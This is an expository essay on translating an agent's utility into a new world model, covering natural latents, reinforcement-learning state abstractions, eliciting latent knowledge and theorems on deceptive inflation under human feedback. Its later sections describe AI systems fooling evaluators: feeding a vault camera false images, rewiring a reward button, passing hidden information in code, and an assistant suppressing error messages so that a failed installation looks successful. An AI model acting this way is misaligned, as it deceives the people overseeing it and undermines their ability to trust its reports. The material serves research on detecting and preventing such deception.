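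Natural latents are a special case of minimal sufficient statistics. A natural latent is both the coarsest summary of $X_1$ that predicts $X_2$ as well as $X_1$ does and the coarsest summary of $X_2$ that predicts $X_1$ as well as $X_2$ does. If $X_1$ is the past and $X_2$ the future, the first summary is the causal state, so the causal state is a natural latent exactly when the future also determines it. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the information the past shares with the future is at most the statistical complexity, with equality exactly when the future determines the causal state. The two-colour lamp has 0.251 bits of shared information and a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits, so its causal state is not a natural latent. A lamp that runs through three colours in a fixed order has 1.585 bits of each, so its position in the cycle is a natural latent.

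### An approximate case

Few real quantities satisfy the conditions exactly, but the theorem also has a version that allows for errors. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{med}$ bits and each observable leaves at most $\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about the redundant latent, then the mediator leaves at most $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about it.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so $\epsilon_{med}$ is zero. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch almost always has the same one. The exceptions occur when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half.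 That range covers about 6 percent of the prior probability, and within it the median is uncertain by roughly one bit, which suggests an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits, compared with 0.058 from the exact calculation.

By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A more careful calculation halves this bound to 0.058 bits, and computing the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04. Before any flips, there is one bit of uncertainty about the median, so knowing the bias removes almost all of it. Someone whose utility function depended on the median could therefore translate that function with little error into any model that explains the flips by a bias.

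However, neither quantity in this example is clearly a natural latent. Carol cannot determine the exact bias from a single batch. She can determine the median, but it doesn't mediate between the batches. Batches with 600 and 900 heads have the same median, yet 900 heads in the first batch make about 900 in the second far more likely than about 600. Rounding the bias is a compromise. With coarse rounding, the two batches usually agree on the value, but it leaves some of their connection unexplained. Finer rounding explains more of the connection but makes agreement rarer.

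### Where the guarantee stops

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if each observable determines the same quantity and the two are independent given its value. The approximate theorem is less useful with many observables because its error bound grows with their number. They therefore recommend grouping observables. For example, treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 gives a much better bound than treating them as 1,000 separate observables.

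An earlier version of the theory used *stochastic* natural latents, which replace redundancy with the weaker requirement that dropping any one observable loses almost no information about the latent. The observables together may still leave the latent uncertain. The bias of a die is a good example, since 999 rolls provide nearly as much information about it as 1,000 do. The translation guarantee is weaker for stochastic latents, so it would help if a deterministic natural latent existed whenever an approximate stochastic one did. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof but withdrew it after finding a fatal flaw. The implication is easy to prove when the conditions hold exactly, but the approximate case remains open.

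The guarantee is also not robust when the agents agree only approximately on the observables. Suppose Alice is certain that two files of 100,000 random bits are identical, while Bob thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they are unrelated. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions, with Alice's as the true distribution, is only 0.0014 bits. Alice's natural latent is the content that the files share. Bob may use the second file as his latent, which in his model leaves about 100 bits of the first file undetermined on average. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the problem and point to another version of their theory that avoids it, based on Solomonoff's method of weighing hypotheses by program length.

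This limit matters because an agent usually adopts a new world model for its better predictions, so the old and new models don't agree exactly on everything. But the theorem requires the agents to agree only on the chosen pair of observables, so it can still apply where the old model already predicted correctly. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that concepts from Newton's physics could carry over to general relativity in this way.

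In a discussion of the paper, a reader proposed a use for the result. A person and an AI system start with the same predictions about some future observations. The AI then gathers information, and the person works out the value of a redundant latent from the AI's latents, without making the observations herself. The reader added that people often care about things that typical sensor observations do not determine, even approximately, and one of the paper's two authors agreed. Whether a smiling person is happy may be one such thing. Several cameras may record the same smile, but the guarantee covers only what each recording determines, which may not include whether the person is happy.

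### Choosing the observables

Predicting all future observations requires someone to decide which variables count as observations. In Shalizi and Moore's account of physical systems, an observer starts with the variables she can measure and finds interesting, and the system's dynamics then determine the causal states. Different variables generally give different causal states. Thermodynamics, for example, describes a fluid by a few totals and averages for the whole system, while hydrodynamics describes it by densities at each location. Shalizi and Moore hold that both descriptions are legitimate because people use them to answer different questions.

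The interval between observations also matters. They consider a litre of gas whose pressure and internal energy are measured once a year. Between measurements, the molecules mix so thoroughly that one measurement doesn't help predict the next. All pasts then merge into a single causal state, and a utility that depended on the pressure would lose every distinction it made. Measuring more often with the same instruments could preserve those distinctions. A designer who chooses the sensors and sampling rate therefore also chooses which values can be preserved.

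Adding more and better sensors preserves more distinctions, but most of them will be ones that nobody values. Shalizi and Moore calculate that, for a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, the causal state contains 33.3 bits if the only observable is internal energy, and $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits if the observable is the complete microscopic state.

An exact summary of that size does no harm to the utility function, since extra distinctions cannot merge two states with different utilities. But if the designer has to compress the summary, the compression favors the wrong information. A street camera's future images depend on the weather, the traffic and the movement of leaves, while a passer-by's distress affects only a few pixels. An information bottleneck gives equal weight to a bit about leaves and a bit about the passer-by, and far more of the bits are about leaves.

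A very detailed target also makes two models harder to match. A classical and a quantum model of the same room may give the same prediction about whether the lamp is on but slightly different predictions for the reading of every sensitive instrument. If the target includes those readings, there may be no state of one model with exactly the same predictions as a state of the other, so there would be no utility to look up. Dropping the readings that nobody cares about would restore the match, but the designer would need to know which readings those are.

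## Theory: predicting rewards, returns and best actions

With a reward function, a designer could tell which readings she can drop. If the leaves in front of a street camera never affect the reward, a summary that only has to predict rewards can leave them out. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn to act from rewards, have worked out what such summaries keep and lose.

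The prediction targets include rewards, returns and best actions. The *immediate reward* is the number an agent gets for its current step. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with the reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The best action in $s$ is the one with the largest $Q^*(s,a)$.

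Suppose the reward is how well a patient feels each day. A minimal statistic that predicts only the immediate reward merges two patients who feel equally well today, even if one has an undetected tumour. A statistic that predicts the return separates them, because the tumour lowers future rewards. A minimal statistic that predicts only the best action merges any two patients for whom the same drug is best, even if one will recover and the other will die.

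### From the whole model to the best action

Li, Walsh and Littman put these targets in order in 2006. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the five conditions they compared, from finest to coarsest:

| What the summary keeps | Two states may merge only if | Does planning with the summary find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | each action gives the same reward and the same probability of moving to each cell | Yes |
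| Returns of every policy | each action has the same expected return, whatever policy follows | Yes |
| Best returns | each action has the same $Q^*$ | Yes |
| Best action and its return | the same action is best and has the same $Q^*$ | Yes |
| Best action | the same action is best | Not always |

Li and his co-authors proved that a summary that meets one condition also meets all the conditions below it.

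In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman illustrate the differences with a small grid world. The agent has a position (X, Y) and can also change a colour or advance a counter. Advancing the counter always gives a reward of −1, while the reward for changing the colour depends on the current colour. The best return achievable after each action therefore depends on X, Y and the colour, but not on the counter. The best action and its return depend only on X and Y, and the best action alone depends only on X.

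An agent that plans with X alone still ends up with a worse policy, even though this summary can represent the best one. Every state in a cell has the same best action, but the states lead to different returns. Planning with the merged model averages over these differences, and the average can favour another action.

Utility translation instead requires that states merged by a summary have the same utility. If a state's utility is its immediate reward, only the first condition in the table guarantees this. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, state A gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while state B gives nothing now and 2 at the next step. With $\gamma = 1/2$, both have a return of 1, so every condition except the first allows them to merge. If they are equally common, the merged cell's translated utility is 1/2, which is wrong for both.

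The designer could translate returns instead of rewards, but a return combines what the agent values with what its old model predicted. If the new model predicts that B's later payment will never arrive, B's return should fall from 1 to 0. A return carried over from the old model would still be 1.

### Self-prediction

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, extend the ordering to agents that cannot observe the state. Such an agent has a history $h$ of observations and actions and computes a summary $z$ from it. After it takes action $a$, it receives a reward $r$ and a new observation $o'$, and computes a new summary $z'$. Three conditions matter here:

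$$\text{reward prediction:}\quad E[r \mid h,a] = E[r \mid z,a]$$

$$\text{self-prediction:}\quad P(z' \mid h,a) = P(z' \mid z,a)$$

$$\text{observation prediction:}\quad P(o' \mid h,a) = P(o' \mid z,a)$$

Ni and colleagues call a summary *observation-predictive* if it satisfies reward prediction and observation prediction, and if the agent can compute $z'$ from $z$, $a$ and $o'$ alone. A *self-predictive* summary, which corresponds to the first condition in the table, satisfies reward prediction and self-prediction. A *return-predictive* summary, which corresponds to the third, merges two histories only if every action has the same $Q^*$ after both.

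An observation-predictive summary is also self-predictive. The agent computes $z'$ from $z$, $a$ and $o'$, and the probabilities of $o'$ depend only on $z$ and $a$, so the probabilities of $z'$ do too. A self-predictive summary is also return-predictive, because $z$ and $a$ determine the expected reward for this step and the probabilities of $z'$. The next summary and action do the same for the next step, and so on.

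Neither implication holds in reverse. A summary of the street can be self-predictive while omitting the leaves that the camera will record. A summary that merges A and B can be return-predictive without predicting their immediate rewards.

By definition, an observation-predictive summary must predict rewards as well as all future observations. The reward condition is necessary for Baisero and Amato's agent because its observations never reveal whether it is carrying the load that earns it a reward. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, states more generally that a summary can predict future observations well and still lose distinctions that affect the reward or the choice of action.

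Self-prediction also has to be combined with another condition, because it only compares summaries with one another. A summary that has the same value $c$ for every history satisfies it perfectly, since the next summary is certain to be $c$, but contains no information about the world. Requiring the summary to predict rewards rules this solution out whenever expected rewards differ between histories.

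Ni and colleagues prove that return prediction can take the place of reward prediction. If a summary satisfies self-prediction and also determines $Q^*$, the agent can recover the expected reward by subtracting the discounted return that it expects from the next step onwards:

$$E[r \mid z,a] = Q^*(z,a) - \gamma\, E\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(z',a') \mid z,a\big].$$

For A this gives $1 - \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 1$, and for B it gives $1 - \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 0$. Both conditions together therefore separate the two states, although returns alone do not.

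### Two summaries that halve the return

A summary can predict what comes next very well and still be useless for choosing actions. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a four-state world. From $s_0$ and $s_3$ the agent moves to $s_1$ or $s_2$, and from there back to $s_0$ or $s_3$. Only $s_2$ gives a reward. The agent has two actions, and the one that leads from $s_0$ to $s_2$ leads from $s_3$ to $s_1$, so it needs to know whether it is in $s_0$ or $s_3$.

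Suppose the designer gathers data from an agent that acts at random, and wants a summary that predicts the next summary without being told the action. The next state is equally likely to be $s_1$ or $s_2$ from both $s_0$ and $s_3$, so the summary can merge $s_0$ and $s_3$. Before the merge, the state has an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the current state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one. After the merge, these figures fall to 1.5 and 0.5 bits. The current summary provides 1 bit of information about the next in both cases, so the designer's measure of success does not reveal the loss.

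An agent that plans with the merged summary earns a return of 0.5, while the best possible return is 1.0. Giving the predictor the agent's action as an input would have separated the states, because the same action has a different result in each. A summary learned by passive observation, as by Shalizi and Moore's observer, can lose the distinctions an agent needs.

Rakelly and colleagues also examine summaries that help to infer which action led from one state to another. These summaries appeal to designers because they omit what the agent cannot influence. In another small world, every action can still be inferred after two states are merged, but the agent must act differently in those states to reach the higher reward. With the states merged, it again earns 0.5 instead of 1.0. Requiring the summary to predict the immediate reward as well makes no difference, because both states give the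 same reward. They differ only in where the actions lead, just as the two patients differed only in what would happen to them later.

The same weaknesses appeared when Rakelly and colleagues trained neural networks on a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. Summaries trained to infer actions contained little information about the fruit's position, since the player does not control the fruit. In a version where the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch fruit, predictions of whether it was open were about as accurate as chance when based on summaries trained without actions. Summaries trained to predict the next summary from the current one and the action worked in both versions.

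### Value equivalence

The same approach can be applied to whole models. A model with limited capacity may represent every transition badly if it tries to represent them all, and most transitions may not matter for the agent's choices. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare models by the calculations an agent would perform with them. Planning algorithms repeatedly apply the *Bellman operator*. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state, it is

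$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = E\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big],$$

where $A$ is the action chosen by the policy and $S'$ the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose that in the true model, a certain state always leads to one where $v$ is 1. In a second model, it leads with equal probability to a state where $v$ is 0 or one where $v$ is 2. The average of $v$ is 1 in both models, so an agent that only ever uses $v$ can work equally well with either. If the agent also had to use $v^2$, the second model would be inadequate, because it gives an average of 2 where the true model gives 1.

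As this example suggests, adding functions or policies leaves fewer acceptable models. For a world with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, Grimm and colleagues prove that $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of possible transition probabilities with at most

$$|S|\,(|S||A| - mk)$$

dimensions. A world with 10 states and 2 actions has 180 free transition probabilities to begin with. Two policies and five functions reduce the bound to 100 dimensions, and two policies and ten functions reduce it to zero, which leaves only the true model. In their experiments, models fitted to value functions led to better policies than models fitted to all transitions, especially when capacity was small.

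### Many rewards at once

The functions that matter to an agent depend on its reward, so a designer who is unsure which reward she will want later needs a summary that works for several. Each additional reward can separate more states. Suppose the agent gets 1 for arriving in state $j$ and 0 for arriving anywhere else. If it takes action $a$ in state $x$, its expected reward at the next step is

$$E[r \mid x,a] = P(j \mid x,a).$$

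A summary that predicts this reward for every $j$ therefore predicts the probability of every transition. With $n$ states, $n-1$ such rewards are enough, because the probabilities add up to 1. Predicting these rewards thus defeats the designer's purpose in starting with rewards, which was to avoid predicting everything.

Rakelly and colleagues prove that full prediction is also enough. If the current summary and the action give as much information as possible about the next summary, then the summary determines the best returns for every reward that depends on the state. This condition rules out a constant summary, which provides no information. They conjecture that no summary containing less information would work for every policy.

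*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for long-term goals, a designer can't avoid this by training the agent to pursue many goals directly without asking it to predict anything. The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully and follows a deterministic policy. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between several such sequences, and each step requires reaching certain states, perhaps while taking certain actions.

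Suppose that for every such goal the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then anyone who knows its policy can estimate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. These choices can reveal a probability. For example, the agent might have to try a transition 100 times and bet with its first action on whether the transition will succeed at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A competent agent bets on the more likely alternative, so the value of $k$ at which it switches is close to $100P$, where $P$ is the transition's probability of success.

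For $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.075 when $P$ is 0.5 and about 0.015 when $P$ is 0.01. The second bound is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's policy may contain no information about a rare transition. The guarantee also does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals implies nothing useful about the transition probabilities.

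In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The theorem applies only to worlds that the agent observes fully, so it does not cover a diamond in a sealed box. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know what an agent would have to learn about latent variables to be equally capable in worlds it observes only partly.

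### Rewards that the new model does not have

All these results start from rewards, values or goals already defined on the states. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, assumes that a task's reward is given as a function of the state and the action, and adds that designing this function is an important problem in practice. Grimm and colleagues compare models that share the same states. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, goals are sets of states and actions.

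Utility translation starts without a reward function on the new model. Suppose an agent that receives one point for every carbon atom bonded to four others adopts a model made of quantum fields. To merge the new states by their rewards, it has to know the expected reward in each state, and so which field configurations contain carbon atoms bonded this way. That knowledge is already the translation, so a designer who could supply it could assign each new state its utility directly and would not need a summary.

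The same difficulty applies to returns and best actions, since the agent calculates returns from rewards and chooses best actions by comparing returns. A better understanding of the world does not remove it either. Kim restates a standard result that an agent with exact probabilities for the hidden states can compute the best return for any reward defined on those states, but in translation the reward's definition on those states is missing.

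A designer can reply that an agent may receive a reward without understanding it. Whenever she is satisfied, she might press a button that sends the agent a 1. This signal is a sensor reading, so both the old and the new model can predict it without containing a definition of diamond. De Blanc's method already assumes that the two models share their sensor readings. If the agent matches states by their predictions for the signal, the objection no longer applies, because nobody has to say what a button press means in terms of quantum fields. The signal may also preserve distinctions that the other observations lose. If Baisero and Amato's agent received its rewards as a signal, predicting that signal would separate the states in which the agent carries the load from those in which it does not.

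A similar workaround exists for best actions. Abel describes methods that group states by what a demonstrator would do in them, which the agent can learn by watching. If a doctor gave the same drug to a patient who will recover and to one who will die, these methods would still group the two patients together.

An agent that uses a signal predicts the signal instead of what the designer wanted it to track. If a convincing fake makes her press the button just as a genuine diamond would, the two states merge. A state in which the agent has rewired the button to send itself the same sequence of 1s merges with them too. As in the vault, the agent can then gain by making the worse of the merged states more common. This is a weaker form of the problem that led Hibbard to reject utilities on percepts. The agent in his example pursues the signal itself, while this one pursues a translated utility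 that cannot distinguish a genuine signal from a corrupted one.

A signal that the agent observes is part of its future observations. Predicting only that signal can make the summary smaller, but it cannot preserve a distinction that is lost when predicting all future observations.

The signal may also stop. Ni and colleagues, for instance, assume their agents receive no rewards after training. An agent that adopts a new model after the signal stops can fit its predictions of the signal only to old records, which may not include situations like the ones it now brings about.

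As long as the designer keeps pressing the button, she translates her values herself, one case at a time. If the agent makes a diamond out of carbon-14, she has to decide whether to reward it, and her decision settles a question that the old utility function left open. She can automate the decision, for example by training a reward model on people's ratings, but the distinctions in the reward signal still come from those people.

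## Theory: predicting human judgments alone

If the distinctions in a reward signal come from people, a designer could directly make people's judgments of outcomes the prediction target. A judgment can be hypothetical, unlike a button press, so an agent can predict what a person would say about outcomes that nobody will ever show her, and the target is still defined after the training signal stops. It is also much narrower than all future observations, because many observed details, such as the leaves in front of a street camera, rarely affect anyone's opinion of what happened.

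A minimal sufficient statistic for predicting only a person's verdicts merges two outcomes exactly when each verdict is equally likely for both. The merging therefore depends on what she says about an outcome, which can differ from how much she would value it if she knew everything about it.

### Two directions of error

Suppose a builder repairs a roof and the owner judges the work from the ground. The roof is either sound or still leaking, and the builder either has or hasn't cleared the rubble from the garden. The owner's utility depends only on whether the roof leaks, which she can't see, but a tidy garden makes her more likely to approve.

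| Outcome | Utility | Probability that she approves |
|---|---|---|
| Sound roof, tidy garden | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sound roof, untidy garden | 1 | 0.6 |
| Leaking roof, tidy garden | 0 | 0.9 |
| Leaking roof, untidy garden | 0 | 0.6 |

The minimal statistic for her verdict has two cells, one for each state of the garden. It merges sound roofs with leaking ones because she cannot tell them apart, and it separates equally good roofs because the rubble changes her answer. If the four outcomes are equally likely, the statistic contains one bit of information, all of it about the rubble, and both cells get a translated utility of 0.5.

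The leaking roof in the tidy garden is a *convincing fake*, an outcome that lacks what people value but that evaluators judge as if it had it. If the summary merges convincing fakes with outcomes that people do value, part of the utility function is lost. Separating equally good outcomes does harm only if the designer has to compress the summary, because information about the rubble then takes up space needed for information about the leak. But if she uses the evaluators' verdict itself as the utility, the agent will prefer a leaking roof in a tidy garden to a sound one in an untidy garden.

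The two errors can also combine. Suppose the owner finds a damp patch under a third of leaking roofs and never approves when she finds one. The approval rate for a leaking roof in a tidy garden falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the same as for a sound roof in an untidy garden, so these two outcomes now merge even though she can detect some leaks. They would separate if she gave reasons as well as a yes or no. A designer who chooses this target therefore also has to choose what question to ask her.

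### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses convincing fakes using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's *predictor* takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos people will like. The search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture.

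If the predictor correctly predicts what the camera will show after such a swap, its latent variables must reflect the swap. The problem is to extract this information. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, which reads these variables and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply training answers only for cases they understand, for example those in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious.

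They describe two reporters that this training could produce. To distinguish them precisely, they suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities. The *direct translator* computes the person's variables from the predictor's. For example, the person may think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor represents what is at each point in space. The translator finds the diamond's position and determines which of the person's three options it matches. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

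In the training cases, people's beliefs are correct, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and fit the data equally well. If people got some of the answers wrong, the human simulator would fit better, because it would reproduce their mistakes. When the predictor foresees a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

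The rule for merging states explains why the training answers cannot determine which reporter is learned. People base their answers on the video and the actions, so these are sufficient for predicting the answers. The direct translator depends on further distinctions, which a minimal statistic for those answers drops. But a trained network need not be minimal, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the direct translator. They look for a training strategy that works in the worst case, so they reject a strategy once they can describe a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent.

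They also restrict the problem to questions with clear answers. They set aside borderline cases, such as the diamond made of carbon-14 or whether an object that a machine assembles from atoms counts as a strawberry. The swapped diamond is not borderline, because people who knew about the swap would agree that the diamond was gone.

### Evaluators with better evidence

More cameras and sensors would let people distinguish more outcomes. Christiano and colleagues think installing them is wise but are not satisfied with relying on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every camera and sensor, and a designer who has to keep adding sensors is using them to protect the diamond from her own system.

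She could instead take the training answers from someone who knows more than the evaluator. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then answers the questions herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. An onlooker may check for only three and miss the one the operator used, so a reporter that imitates this onlooker makes mistakes in training. A reporter that imitates an onlooker who checks for all hundred avoids those mistakes, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands, such as a way to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

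AI assistants could teach people some of that physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that the reporter could then imitate the best-informed people that the available resources allow, and that these people may still understand less than the predictor uses. Training a neural network to make predictions can take fewer resources than working out an explanation that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does, which might take far more resources to train than one that predicts how proteins fold.

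One could also search for the change to people's own world model that would let them predict the videos best, and have them answer questions with the improved model. But the best model may have no variable for diamonds. People who adopted it could predict the camera images but would no longer know how to tell whether the diamond was there, which is the problem utility translation was supposed to solve.

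In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, held a contest for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Some entrants suggested training the reporter on the answers of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. The center's *ELK prize results* replies that the reporter may extrapolate only to an evaluator somewhat more careful than those it was trained on, who still misses some tampering.

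Each of these remedies helps by making people's answers depend on more of the world, so that fewer outcomes merge. But a minimal statistic that only has to predict those answers still merges any two outcomes that the improved evaluators would judge alike. The worst-case replies don't estimate how often the remaining failures would occur.

### Evidence other than the answers

Since both reporters fit the answers, Christiano and colleagues look for other ways to favour the direct translator. One is to penalise complexity, which might favour the translator because a human simulator has to contain a model of a person, while a direct translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. This works if the predictor is simple, but the translation becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, and imitating a person may eventually be simpler.

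Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on computing time more promising. The predictor has already done most of the computation needed to infer what happened, and the translator can reuse it, while the simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning for each question. The penalty fails if that reasoning is easy to reproduce on the training questions. They cannot rule out that some set of questions is hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage, and they leave this to further research.

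Some contest entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because the two reporters respond differently to hidden changes. If two worlds produce identical videos, but the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond in the other, only the direct translator's answers differ between them. The Alignment Research Center replies that a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and describe a randomly chosen world that a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers would then differ between the two worlds for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

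Other entrants tried to fix this by rewarding answers that help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. A reporter could still pass the second AI information in code, for example by making up facts about the far side of the moon, which no camera in the vault could contradict. The organisers awarded prizes to proposals that blocked the simplest codes, because defeating those proposals required more pessimistic assumptions.

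The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later proposed examining why the predictor expects to see a diamond. The method starts from cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, and looks for an explanation of the prediction in terms of the predictor's internal workings. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. For a new plan, one checks whether the same explanation still applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a matching fake between two frames, nobody could detect the swap from the video, but the test flags the plan because the picture now stays the same for a different reason.

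This approach needs a definition of explanation, which the researchers were still trying to formulate, and a way to find explanations in large networks, which they expected to be hard. It may also flag cases where the diamond is safe. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the original cases, a clever new defence that keeps it safe is an unfamiliar reason for it to appear on camera.

The researchers suggest adding a pressure plate under the diamond and asking why the plate and the camera agree. Normally they agree because the diamond is safe, including after a successful defence. If a robber tampers with both, they agree for a different reason. The Alignment Research Center considers this approach plausible but leaves open whether it would work, because that depends on the unfinished theory of explanation. If it did work, the extra distinctions would come from the predictor's internal structure,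 and people's judgments would serve mainly to select the original cases.

### An evaluator who sees only part of what happens

Christiano and colleagues argue from possible cases, while Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove theorems about *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a training method that developers widely use to adapt language models. People compare pairs of behaviours, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the agent learns to maximize the reward model's score. The human verdict thus serves as the agent's utility, so errors in either direction affect what the agent does.

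In their model, a sequence of states $s$ has a true return $G(s)$, which measures how good it is for the person. She sees only the observations $O(s)$. From these she forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which gives the probability that any sequence $s'$ is what really happened. Her estimate of the return is

$$G_{obs}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

When she compares two behaviours, she usually prefers the one with the higher estimate, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. With unlimited comparisons, her choice frequencies are enough to calculate the differences between her estimates. If each state always produces the same observation, the reward model therefore learns $G_{obs}$, up to a constant, when it should learn $G$. Lang and colleagues call their assumptions about her choices optimistic, because real people are less consistent.

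All sequences with the same observations have the same $G_{obs}$, so convincing fakes merge with what they imitate. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{obs}(\pi)$ the average of her estimates. The agent learns to maximize $J_{obs}$. For each sequence, Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{obs}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{obs}(s)).$$

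A bar over either symbol denotes its average under a policy. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{obs}$, so the person overestimates it more and it looks better. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$, so the person underestimates it less but it is worse. For example, a student overjustifies if she spends a whole weekly meeting proving to her supervisor that she has been working and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

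Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur under certain conditions. The observations have to be a fixed function of the states. There must be a truly best policy $\pi^*$ that doesn't maximize $J_{obs}$, and a policy $\pi_{obs}$ that maximizes $J_{obs}$ but isn't truly best. Then $\pi_{obs}$ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. This follows from the definitions, because for every policy

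$$J_{obs}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

The policy $\pi_{obs}$ has a higher $J_{obs}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, so its $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must be higher. This requires either a higher $\bar E^+$ or a lower $\bar E^-$. A higher $\bar E^+$ together with the higher $J_{obs}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower $\bar E^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality, in which the shift in evaluation error in favour of $\pi_{obs}$ is at least as large as the true return that $\pi_{obs}$ loses.

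If the person knows exactly which policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly, $J_{obs}$ equals $J$ and the errors disappear. She would in effect recalculate each cell's average value for each policy, which the agent in the vault example could not do. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions about the person unrealistic.

### Hiding a failed installation

In their main example, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5 from the total. The assistant can also suppress error messages with a command, in which case a failure subtracts $5 + r$, because the person dislikes having failures hidden from her.

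She sees only a log. If it mentions the drivers and nothing else, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the error. She gives the second possibility a probability of $p_H$. An open failure lowers her estimate by 5, while a hidden one lowers it by $p_H(5 + r)$. Hiding errors therefore looks better to her whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, the assistant learns not to hide errors only if the human suspects that, when the log is silent, there is a hidden failure more than five times out of six. The table gives average returns for two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and $p_H$ is 0.5. In the second, it installs successfully one time in ten and $p_H$ is 0.9.

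| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True return, case 1 | Her estimate, case 1 | True return, case 2 | Her estimate, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

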